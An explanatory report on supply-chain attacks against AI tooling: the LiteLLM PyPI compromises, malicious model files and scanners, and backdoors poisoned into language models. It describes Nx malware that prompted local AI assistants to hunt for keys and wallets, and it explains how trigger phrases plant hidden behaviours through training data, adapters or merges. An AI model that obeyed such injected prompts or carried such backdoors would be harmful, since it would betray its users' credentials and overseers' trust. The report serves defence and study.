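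LiteLLM is an especially good target because it sits between applications and several model providers, and needs keys for all of them. Its users may have put credentials in one place that would otherwise be spread across many machines. The October malware tried to read the database where the LiteLLM proxy stores those keys. It also looked for the login files of the coding assistants Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor.

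In an earlier attack, in August 2025, attackers published eight malicious versions of Nx, an npm package that developers use to build and test software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*, the malware prompted any AI assistant it found on the machine to search for tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then posted the results publicly under the victim's GitHub account, where the attackers or anyone else could collect them. The malicious versions stayed up for five hours and 20 minutes. In a second wave, the attackers used stolen tokens to make companies' private code public.

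### LiteLLM in March

The first attack on LiteLLM came through Trivy, an open-source scanner made by Aqua that checks software for known flaws. Attackers had already broken into Trivy once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Aqua replaced its credentials after disclosing that break-in on 1 March, but did not cancel all the old ones at once. For a few days, an attacker with one working credential could have used it to copy the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy.

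JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* notes that LiteLLM's pipeline downloaded the newest version of the security scanner Trivy for every scan, without checking the file against a known fingerprint. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two further causes: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and the long-lived passwords for publishing releases were stored there. Trivy could therefore read those passwords, although it didn't need them.

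On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 13 minutes later. They did not need to change the source code on GitHub. The malware collected cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords, encrypted them, and sent them to outside servers, one of which had an address that looked like LiteLLM's.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, noticed the attack because it crashed his computer. The start-up file launched another copy of Python, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine stopped. This happened inside the code editor Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). InfoQ reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this bug.

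The attackers also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account and used it to close the public discussion of the attack. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that hundreds of bots filled the discussion with irrelevant comments. Thirteen users reported the malware through PyPI's own form, which the attackers could not close.

Published accounts disagree about how long the malware was available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more credible because its staff blocked the releases. By PyPI's timings, the first report arrived at about noon, more than half an hour after FutureSearch says PyPI had already acted. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential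 Stealer* also puts the exposure at two hours or more. An engineer who relied on the 40-minute figure could wrongly conclude that an installation at 12:30 was safe. LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice, telling anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check.

The number of downloads does not equal the number of victims, because an automated build system may download the same file many times, and version 1.82.7 did nothing unless somebody loaded the proxy. But 69% of the malicious downloads that FutureSearch counted were of 1.82.8, the version with the start-up file. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate internet domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco.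 A domain's presence in the archive does not prove that thieves later broke into the company.

LiteLLM's developers stopped all releases for a week while outside specialists investigated. They compared the 20 most recent clean releases with the source code on GitHub and found no differences. The developers also rebuilt the pipeline. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes separate environments for scans and tests, a separate repository for publishing, signed container images, and short-lived credentials. These changes address two causes of the attack, the shared environment and the long-lived passwords. The remaining cause was the unchecked download of the newest Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff had said in March that the team was still pinning its pipeline's tools to specific versions.

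### Credentials that open the next package

TeamPCP attacked another package, telnyx, as well as LiteLLM. PyPI attributes the malicious telnyx releases, which took three hours and 42 minutes to remove, to the same exposure of credentials through Trivy. Attackers can use the credentials stolen in one attack to carry out the next, and malware that repeats this cycle by itself is called a worm.

The first large worm of this kind, Shai-Hulud, spread through npm in September 2025. It searched each infected machine for npm credentials and used them to publish malicious versions of other packages that the victim maintained. On 11 May 2026 the security company Aikido discovered a new wave, nicknamed Mini Shai-Hulud. It affected packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, and from the French model developer Mistral AI. LiteLLM reported that the wave included more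 than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. Some of the malicious releases carried valid attestations.

A little arithmetic explains how a wave can grow so large. The average number of further packages that each poisoned package leads to is

R = n × s × u

where n is the number of machines that install it, s is the share of those machines that hold a credential for publishing another package, and u is the share of those credentials that the attacker uses before somebody cancels them. Suppose that 10,000 machines install the package, one in 1,000 holds such a credential, and the attacker uses one in five. Then R is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 2. The number of newly poisoned packages doubles each round, and the total passes 170 in the seventh. These inputs are invented, and real packages differ enormously in how many people install them. But if R falls below 1, the worm tends to die out, and it can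 fall in three ways. Waiting before installing new releases reduces n, not storing lasting credentials reduces s, and cancelling stolen ones quickly reduces u.

The malware in Mistral's package, mistralai 2.4.6, ran only when a program loaded the package, so people who had installed it but not yet used it had a chance to avoid infection. LiteLLM's users were not at risk from this wave, even though LiteLLM can call Mistral's models, because its developers had written their own code to contact Mistral's service instead of using its package. In March, Jim Fan, an AI director at NVIDIA, had similarly argued for replacing long chains of dependencies with small custom programs. That is sound advice for a simple task like sending a request over the internet, but poor advice for encryption, where a company's own code would probably contain worse mistakes than the package it replaced.

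### LiteLLM in October

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's rebuilt pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, according to the project's own account (LiteLLM, 2026). This time the attackers had obtained enough rights to operate the new defences rather than bypass them.

The cause went back almost five months, to 27 May, when somebody accidentally published a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. According to the developers' later analysis, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for cancellation but never cancelled the master key.

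On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it. The agent system held a GitHub token so that it could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to an owner of the whole organisation, although a token with narrower rights would have been enough. The attacker took it, gained access to all of LiteLLM's repositories, and then stole the tokens of two more engineers.

After March, LiteLLM had allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish releases. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the team had loosened this rule at the start of that week so that two engineers could deliver fixes to customers every day. This let the attacker start the release with one stolen account and approve it with another. A third account deleted the pipeline's records.

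The attacker also changed the pipeline to fetch its source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm. The genuine repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. The look-alike name worked because an automated system compares names exactly but cannot determine which one its owners meant. The source code published on GitHub as version 1.107.0 was clean.

PyPI offered the malicious package from 11:39 UTC until about 13:20. The Vanguard USA reports about 49,000 downloads, a figure the security company Wiz took from public download data. LiteLLM's container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, were affected until 14:20. They had been safe in March because they used fixed versions of their dependencies, but this time the attackers replaced the images too, including the one labelled "latest".

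The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes two pieces of malware in the release, one that stole credentials and one that checked a GitHub page every hour for instructions. Both ran whenever Python started. About four and a half hours after the first data left the victims' machines, Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they could use. Affected users had to replace every key on the machine as well as remove the package, because removing it did not secure credentials that had already been stolen.

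LiteLLM's developers cancelled the tokens involved and temporarily removed everyone except one unaffected person from their GitHub organisation. They first said that an AI coding tool had left tokens in a log. They later said that some of their early statements had been wrong, and published the explanation involving the master key instead. Early incident reports are useful for deciding what to delete, but are weak evidence of the cause.

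### What openness contributed

The October attack began with a key that anyone could read, because the project was developed in a public repository. A private repository would have hidden the key, but not necessarily for long. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that the intruders in the March attack made 70 of the targeted company's private repositories public.

It is less clear that open source helped the attackers in March. LiteLLM's public script showed that its pipeline always fetched the newest version of Trivy, so an attacker could have chosen LiteLLM as a victim in advance. But the attackers did not need to, because the poisoned scanner would have run in any pipeline that downloaded it, including those of closed products, and sent back whatever credentials it found there.

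Openness helped outsiders understand both attacks. McMahon could open the package on his own computer and see that GitHub had no matching release. Other researchers studied it at the same time, and PyPI's records let FutureSearch estimate how many people had downloaded it. In October, several security companies published analyses on the day of the attack without having to ask LiteLLM for a copy.

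The first alarm in March was partly luck, however, since McMahon noticed a crash rather than suspicious code. Automated checks catch malicious releases early more dependably. Sonatype claims that its tools blocked both March versions for its customers within seconds, but it sells those tools and outsiders can't easily test the claim. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from researchers it trusts and automatically blocks a package after enough of them, as it did with telnyx. In October 2026 somebody caught a malicious release of Tensorlake, a package for building AI applications, about 11 minutes after it appeared. At the same download rate, if PyPI had removed the March versions of LiteLLM that quickly, people would have downloaded them about 8,600 times instead of 119,000.

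Attackers can do the same thing at a closed-source vendor. In 2020 intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, changed the build system of SolarWinds, a company whose software manages computer networks. The altered updates began going out in March and reached about 18,000 customers. Nobody exposed them until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own systems. Customers had no public source code to compare with what they had installed.

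The difference between nine months for SolarWinds and two hours for LiteLLM is weaker evidence for openness than it looks, because the attackers had different aims. The SolarWinds intruders were spies who used their access sparingly to stay hidden, while LiteLLM's attackers took everything they could at once. Patient attackers can hide in open projects too, and the XZ Utils backdoor went unnoticed for five weeks. A closed vendor also knows its customers and can call them, whereas PyPI has no list of the people who installed a package.

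LiteLLM customers who got their software from the company's private registry were not affected in October. LiteLLM has since announced a private registry through which organisations will get fixes for the most severe flaws before users of the public version do, because AI agents can quickly turn a published fix into an attack.

### Why the totals differ

Estimates of the number of malicious packages vary too widely to be measuring the same thing. For 2025, Sonatype counted more than 450,000, about 23 times as many as the 19,484 counted by the security company Kaspersky. The total depends on which registries are covered and whether ten malicious versions of one package count as one case or ten. A running total can also be much larger than a single year's new discoveries.

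The largest difference may come from what counts as malicious. In November 2025, Amazon's researchers described a single campaign that had added more than 150,000 packages to npm to collect cryptocurrency rewards. These packages wasted the registry's space but did not steal passwords. If Sonatype included them, they would make up a third of its total. People create 700 to 800 new projects a day on PyPI, malicious or not, which is fewer than 300,000 a year. Most of Sonatype's packages must therefore have been somewhere else, unless it counted many versions of each.

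These totals don't measure danger well, because they count a look-alike package that nobody installs the same as LiteLLM, whose malicious versions people downloaded 119,000 times in one morning. The shop would learn more about its risk from the number of downloads, the time before removal, and what the malware could access.

### Fixed versions

The simplest defence is to pin a dependency, which means naming the exact version to install. If the shop's engineers had pinned LiteLLM at 1.82.6, the releases of 24 March would not have affected them. FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM and found that 2,054 (88%) would have allowed a malicious version to be installed.

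PyPI gave a lower estimate, that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations during the attack fetched the newest version. The two figures are compatible. Developers of shared packages usually allow a range of versions, because two packages that require different versions of LiteLLM cannot be installed together. Engineers who build a finished application can be stricter by keeping a lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency, including transitive ones, with a fingerprint of each file. A lock file protects the application that uses it, but not other people who install a package from the same developer.

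The fingerprints matter because a version number alone does not guarantee that a release's contents stay the same. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen token could add a new file to an old, trusted release on PyPI. Willison quotes PyPI's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

More people now seem to take such precautions. By October, LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 in the time that PyPI offered the bad version. The 49,000 downloads of the bad version were about 21% of that number, around half the share in March. The comparison is rough, because it applies a weekly average to a particular hour and a half, and some users may have updated on a different day.

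Pinning a package to one version keeps out later malicious releases, but it also keeps out fixes for existing flaws, so somebody has to update the pinned versions. A small company may forget its packages after pinning them. Programs such as Dependabot can propose updates automatically, but engineers then need another way to avoid accepting a poisoned one.

### Waiting a few days

With a waiting period, the installer ignores any release newer than a set age. PyPI gives three days as an example, and the installers uv and pip can both apply such a rule to everything they install. LiteLLM's malicious versions stayed available for less than three hours in March and less than two in October, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them.

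Urgent repairs also arrive as new releases, so a waiting period can delay them. Dependabot therefore skips the wait for security updates by default, and PyPI recommends combining the waiting period with a scanner that looks for known flaws. For most companies, the wait probably does little harm. If half the flaws in third-party components are still present after almost a year, three extra days add little to the delay.

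Waiting to install new releases would still give some protection if everybody did it, because scanners and researchers can inspect a package without waiting for a victim, and they have longer to do so as more users wait. But nobody would install a bad release early and notice a problem, and a crash on a user's machine is what led to the discovery in March. Attackers could also respond by writing malware that stays quiet for a week. A three-day wait would have been useless against a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils.

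### Publishing without a lasting password

Projects can also make their credentials harder to steal. With PyPI's Trusted Publishing, a maintainer registers a particular pipeline in advance. When the pipeline has a release ready, the service that runs it confirms its identity to PyPI, which issues a credential that soon expires, so nobody has to store a long-lived password. LiteLLM adopted this system after the March attack, which FutureSearch had said it would have prevented.

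That was probably right about March, when the attackers used a stolen password to upload files directly. Trusted Publishing did not help in October, because the attackers controlled the registered pipeline and PyPI issued the credential as usual. A project that uses Trusted Publishing needs to protect its pipeline. It also depends on one of the few build services that PyPI supports, such as GitHub or GitLab, so a stolen GitHub account can be enough to publish a package.

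| Control | LiteLLM in March | LiteLLM in October | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact versions with fingerprints | Protected users who had them | Protected users who had them | Somebody has to keep updating them |
| Waiting three days | Would have protected users | Would have protected users | Urgent repairs need an exception |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would probably have stopped the upload | In use, but did not stop it | Dependence on a few build services |
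| Approval tied to one laptop | No effect on a direct upload | Might have stopped it if still in force | Slower releases |

Users can adopt the first two controls without waiting for every maintainer to do better. The last two protect everyone who installs the package, including people who have never heard of lock files, but they depend on a small team following its rules even when it is busy. LiteLLM's developers relaxed the laptop rule to get fixes to customers faster, and the rising number of reported flaws puts every maintainer under similar pressure. Cancelling the exposed key in May would have taken them much less effort than any of these controls, and would have closed the route that the attackers used in October.

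## Can a downloaded model attack the computer that loads it?

Some model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens the file. Engineers expect a package to run code on their machines, but they tend to think of a model file as data, like a photograph. Code in a model file can give its publisher access to the same kinds of keys and passwords that LiteLLM's attackers stole, and the model may still work perfectly.

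Suppose the shop wants to sort customer reviews into happy and unhappy ones. Its engineers find a suitable model on Hugging Face and load it with two lines of Python. Whether running those lines is dangerous depends on the file's format, the software that reads it, and the settings.

### A file made of instructions

At the end of training, a model exists only in a computer's memory, as large tables of numbers and the Python objects that connect them. To share the model, the developer has to save it to a file. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle, which PyTorch's saving function uses. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and a computer loads the file by carrying out those instructions in order.

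*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains which instructions are risky. Most do routine work, such as adding a number to a list. But an import instruction can fetch by name any function installed on the machine, and an invocation instruction can call that function with inputs that the file supplies. Other instructions can alter objects that already exist outside the model. Harmless files also need these instructions, for example to call the PyTorch function that rebuilds a table of weights. An attacker can use them to fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system and call it with any command they choose.

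A command placed in a model file can run while the file loads, so testing the model's answers comes too late to stop it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) illustrates this with two model files, one harmless and one with an added command that deletes everything on the disk.

Developers adopted pickle because it can save almost any Python object, including a researcher's unusual design, without extra work. PyTorch can also read these files in a restricted mode, which rebuilds tables of numbers and other simple values and blocks all other imports.

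### What safetensors leaves open

Safetensors files, Hugging Face's alternative, contain no instructions for the computer to run. Each file starts with a header that lists every table of weights with its dimensions and position. The rest is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. An attacker can put wrong numbers in the file, including numbers that give the model a hidden behaviour, but cannot name a function for the computer to call.

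However, a model also needs code to run it. For a common design, that code comes from a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers. For a new design, the publisher may supply Python files alongside the weights. Transformers runs these files if the engineer sets the `trust_remote_code` option, so loading a model with safe weights can still run untrusted code.

Configuration files, which tell the loading program what to build, can also be dangerous. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with Keras, a framework that describes a model's layers in a plain text file. The file could name an ordinary Python function in place of a layer, even one that starts other programs, and Keras would run it during loading, even with "safe mode" switched on. Keras's developers then limited imports to trusted modules, most of them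 Keras's own. The researchers got around this limit by using a function inside Keras that switches safe mode off.

The researchers found six such flaws in total, in Keras and Skops, a format for simpler statistical models that Hugging Face promotes as secure. In one case, Skops checked a function's full name but ignored the first half when loading, so it could approve one function and run another. The developers have fixed all six. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

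That description is fair for Keras files, but it doesn't seem to apply to every format. The risk grows with how much a file can make the loading program do.

| Format | What the file contains | What loading it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, unrestricted | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Call any Python function on the machine |
| Pickle, in PyTorch's restricted mode | The same instructions | Rebuild weights and simple values, and refuse the rest |
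| Keras and Skops | A text description of the model's parts, with weights | Build whatever parts the loader's checks allow |
| ONNX | A list of predefined calculations, with weights | Set up those calculations |
| Safetensors | Numbers and their layout | Copy the numbers into memory |

Researchers disagree about whether ONNX files can carry injected code. The safetensors study lists ONNX among the formats that can, whereas Digregorio and colleagues think it unlikely because the calculations in an ONNX file come from a fixed list. They add that outside libraries can extend the list, which may explain the disagreement.

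The safetensors library could contain mistakes too. *PickleBall* (2025) cites a 2023 review of the library by the security company Trail of Bits, as well as research on hijacking Hugging Face's service for converting models to safetensors. A converter has to read the old pickle file first, so a malicious file could attack the converter.

### Where flagged models end up

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, investigated what happens after a scanner reports a threat. They searched GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026, and noted which of the projects using those names also publish packages. They then used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and searched Spaces, the web applications that people run on Hugging Face. In an earlier study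 of developers' discussions, Nguyen and colleagues found that unsafe loading was among the most frequently reported problems.

| Where they looked | Flagged models they found there | How widely |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models derived from them |
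| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

They then examined how 1,156 Python files use the models. They replaced each model's name with a marker, converted the code into a graph of how values move through the program, and used software to find patterns that recur around the marker. After removing duplicates, they had 195 patterns. None checked who had published the model or compared the file with a known fingerprint. Some programs did test a condition before loading, but only to decide which model to use or whether they already had a copy.

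This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, though some projects may make them. The software kept only the most frequent patterns for each framework, so it would have missed checks made by only a few projects. It also discarded every text string except the model's name. Engineers pin a model to an exact version by writing that version's identifier as a text string, so the software probably could not detect pinning.

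### One classifier with 655,000 downloads

The researchers' main example is *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, a Hugging Face model that the shop might well choose for its reviews. It labels text as positive, neutral or negative, and people have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. Its page lists 12 languages and describes an ordinary training run of about 33 minutes in May 2023, which saved the weights in PyTorch's pickle-based format.

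Protect AI flagged the model because loading it could run code. Nguyen and colleagues found its name in 594 places across 449 repositories, and in 82 Spaces. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to the safetensors format.

A flag can refer to three different problems. An unsafe format means a file could carry harmful code, which is true of every pickle file. A vulnerability is a mistake in the program that reads the file, like those in Keras, and users fix it by updating the program. A malicious payload is harmful code that someone has put in a particular file, and only this is evidence that anyone meant harm. Nguyen and colleagues call all 16,977 models "vulnerable", and at one point "confirmed malicious artifacts", but they don't describe anything harmful that the classifier does. On the published evidence, the classifier is an ordinary model in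 an unsafe format. If its publisher has added a safetensors copy since 2023, Transformers would normally load that instead.

The number of places where the name appears also overstates the danger. One of the projects they cite is activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks, which publishes container images. The code that names the classifier is written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, while pickle is a Python format, so the program presumably sends text to Hugging Face's servers and never loads the file itself. An image of that program would contain the model's name but not necessarily its weights. The most frequently named flagged model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software.

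Nguyen and colleagues list much of this among the study's limitations. A model's name in a program's code does not prove that the program loads the model, and the scanner's labels may be wrong. The researchers describe their totals as an estimate of possible exposure, not of actual attacks. The totals could also be too low, because the search missed programs that assemble a model's name while running.

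To better gauge the real danger, the researchers looked for places where a program loaded a flagged model with a function that its particular threat could exploit. They found 554 and counted 553 as unprotected. But that count treats a missing safety option as if the developer had switched the protection off. In 16 of the cases, a program loaded a Keras model without mentioning safe mode, which is on by default. PyTorch's restricted mode has also been the default since January 2025. In another 261 cases, the developer had either left out or disabled an option in PyTorch or Transformers, and the study does not separate the two. The risk is clearest where a developer chose it, such as in the 48 cases that explicitly allowed Transformers to run a publisher's code.

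### How scanners decide

Of the five large model hubs that Digregorio and colleagues compared, only Hugging Face documents any scanning. It runs a general virus scanner on every file. A second program, PickleScan, lists the functions a pickle file would import and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous names. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog add their own scans, and the label users see is the most severe result.

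A file can use the same function for harmful or harmless purposes. Python's `getattr` looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, while the popular image-recognition model YOLO11 uses it to find the code for one of its own layers. All three scanners that Qin and colleagues tried flagged YOLO11, which the researchers judged harmless. In Nguyen's study, 100 of the 419 models fine-tuned from flagged models came from YOLO11, more than from any other, so nearly a quarter of the spread through fine-tuning seems to start from a false alarm.

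Qin and colleagues tested the three scanners, and their own tool DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner could open, which makes PickleScan look better than it is. Seven of the malicious files hide their instructions in places that PyTorch reads but the scanners don't. None of the three older scanners could scan any of these seven files, so PickleScan's score of 0% excludes them.

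DITTO lets the framework find the instructions as it normally would, then records the risky ones without running them. A language model reads the record and judges what the file is meant to do. The results are impressive, but the same team built the tool and assembled the test. The results also depend heavily on the language model. With the small model GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. The one attempt the researchers describe failed, but they do not rule out that better ones could succeed.

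False alarms matter a great deal because malicious files are rare. If a share m of all files is malicious, and a scanner catches every one of them but also flags a share f of the harmless files, then the share of its alarms that are real is

m / (m + f × (1 − m))

If one file in 10,000 were malicious, a figure chosen only for illustration, PickleScan's false-positive rate of 28.7% would produce about 2,870 false alarms for each malicious file, and DITTO's 0.7% would produce about 70. Real attacks do seem scarce. Digregorio and colleagues mention research that monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models. By April 2025, Protect AI had reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models.

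Hugging Face's most severe label, "unsafe", is no more reliable on this evidence. Among recent popular models, Qin and colleagues found 21 pickle files with that label, inspected them all by hand and found nothing malicious. They also found nothing malicious in 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face showed no valid result, but they did not check the thousands marked "safe" or "caution" in the same way.

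Scanners can miss malicious files and flag harmless ones. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited the flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. The flaws had been public for several weeks, and the researchers did not disguise the files. Hugging Face labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners could read that format. PickleScan missed a malicious pickle file because its name ended in `.skops`, but detected it once the researchers renamed it. Harmless Keras models that contained a custom function were labelled "Unsafe".

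### Defaults reach people that warnings miss

Even an accurate warning on a model's page helps only the people who read the page. The shop's program requests the classifier by name, and the library downloads and loads it without showing the warning. Nguyen and colleagues want download functions to display the warning or require approval. That would help, but if most warnings are false, engineers will soon click past them.

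Reassuring names can also give users false confidence. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had shared or loaded models how comfortable they would be running short pieces of code. With Keras's safe mode on rather than off, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the share who worried about the model running code fell from 83% to 15%, even though the researchers had already broken safe mode in several ways. The sample was small and came partly from social media, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

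A safe default protects people who don't know about the danger. PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, made the restricted mode the default for loading files. Programs that loaded models the old way became safer when their owners updated PyTorch, without any change to their code. But many people do not update. Digregorio and colleagues found that versions of Keras from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer versions.

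The other difficulty is that restrictions also block harmless models. PickleBall, a tool that works out which functions a model needs and blocks the rest, failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, and 36 of the 51 were versions of YOLO. An engineer with a deadline may then turn the protection off. One program in Nguyen's study explicitly disables PyTorch's restricted mode when loading a flagged model, though the study gives no reason. A library can also leave its users unprotected. Nguyen and colleagues class the YOLO software's loading function as having no safeguard, so PyTorch's new default may not protect people who use it.

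Pickle may be disappearing among new models, which would make these problems matter less. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The other 90.7% don't necessarily all use safetensors, because there are other safe formats, and a repository with a pickle file may also offer a safetensors copy.

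That sample excludes older models, such as the 2023 classifier, and many people still use them. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites research that found monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models grew from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Some of that increase must reflect the growth of Hugging Face itself. There seems to be no current figure for the share of all downloads in safe formats.

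The shop's engineers can avoid most of the danger without waiting for better scanners. Transformers has an option that accepts only safetensors files and stops with an error if there are none. If the classifier exists only as a pickle file, they can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys, and copy only the new file to the shop's server.

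## Can poisoned data or altered weights hide a harmful behaviour?

Converting a model to safetensors removes any code from the file but copies the weights exactly, so harmful behaviour trained into them survives. Such behaviour is usually a backdoor, which stays hidden until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on 10,000 past conversations, and an intruder has added 200 in which the customer mentions a "blue heron" and the assistant approves a full refund. Training adjusts the weights to make each recorded reply more likely. The genuine conversations teach the model to refuse refunds that break the policy, and the added ones teach it to grant them. Only the phrase reliably separates the two groups, so the model can fit both by granting these refunds only when the phrase appears.

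The engineers then test the assistant with ordinary questions and find nothing wrong, because none of the questions mentions a blue heron. They have almost no chance of guessing the trigger, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors in three models with 7 to 20 billion weights. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, while the models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. With two-word triggers, at most 0.3% of ordinary requests set off the backdoor.

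*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic or a writing style rather than a phrase, or only to several triggers together. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, so a developer could test a model thoroughly and then set off the backdoor by adapting it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that, with some backdoors, words other than the intended trigger could also produce the harmful response, which gives a tester a slightly better chance of finding them.

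*You Are the Trigger* traces the idea back to 2013. The best-known early demonstration is *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign recogniser to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign had a small sticker on it. They assumed that the attacker carried out the training, perhaps as a contractor. With language models, an attacker can also tamper with the training data without running the training, because developers use text that anyone can write.

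### Where the poison gets in

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that "poisoning" means different things depending on what the attacker can change. Five points of entry matter for a shared model.

| Point of entry | What the attacker does | Who receives the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Gets pages into a crawl and past the developer's filters | Users of every model trained on that crawl |
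| Shared dataset | Contributes examples, or changes what the dataset links to | Everyone who trains on it |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Fine-tunes a popular model on poisoned examples and publishes it | Everyone who downloads it or builds on it |
| Adapter | Publishes a small file of extra weights | People who add it to their own copy of a model |
| Merged model | Publishes a model that somebody else merges with others | Users of the merged model, if the backdoor survives |

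Adapters are popular because they change a model's behaviour without replacing the whole file. An engineer who has carefully checked the main model can therefore still install a backdoor along with an adapter. Merging is less predictable. If somebody averages two models that were fine-tuned from the same parent, the result is

merged weights = parent + ½ × (changes in A) + ½ × (changes in B)

When two models are merged in equal parts, a backdoor in one of them enters the merged model at half strength. That may be too weak to work, but nobody can confirm this without knowing the trigger.

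Someone who publishes a derivative controls its whole training but reaches only the people who download it. Poisoning web data may reach far more people, though the attacker controls only the poisoned data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that this is feasible. Many image datasets are lists of links, so an attacker can buy an expired domain that some of the links point to and put different images there. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% (roughly 40,000 images) of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller relative of LAION-5B.

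### The 250-document study

Researchers long assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute challenged this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

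The team hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. Each one began like an ordinary text, continued with the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), and ended in several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, a harmless behaviour that researchers can measure without further training. The team also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

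To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability of each token given the text before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The team regarded a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200.

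The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model read 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model it was 0.0035%. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, yet the attack worked about equally well.

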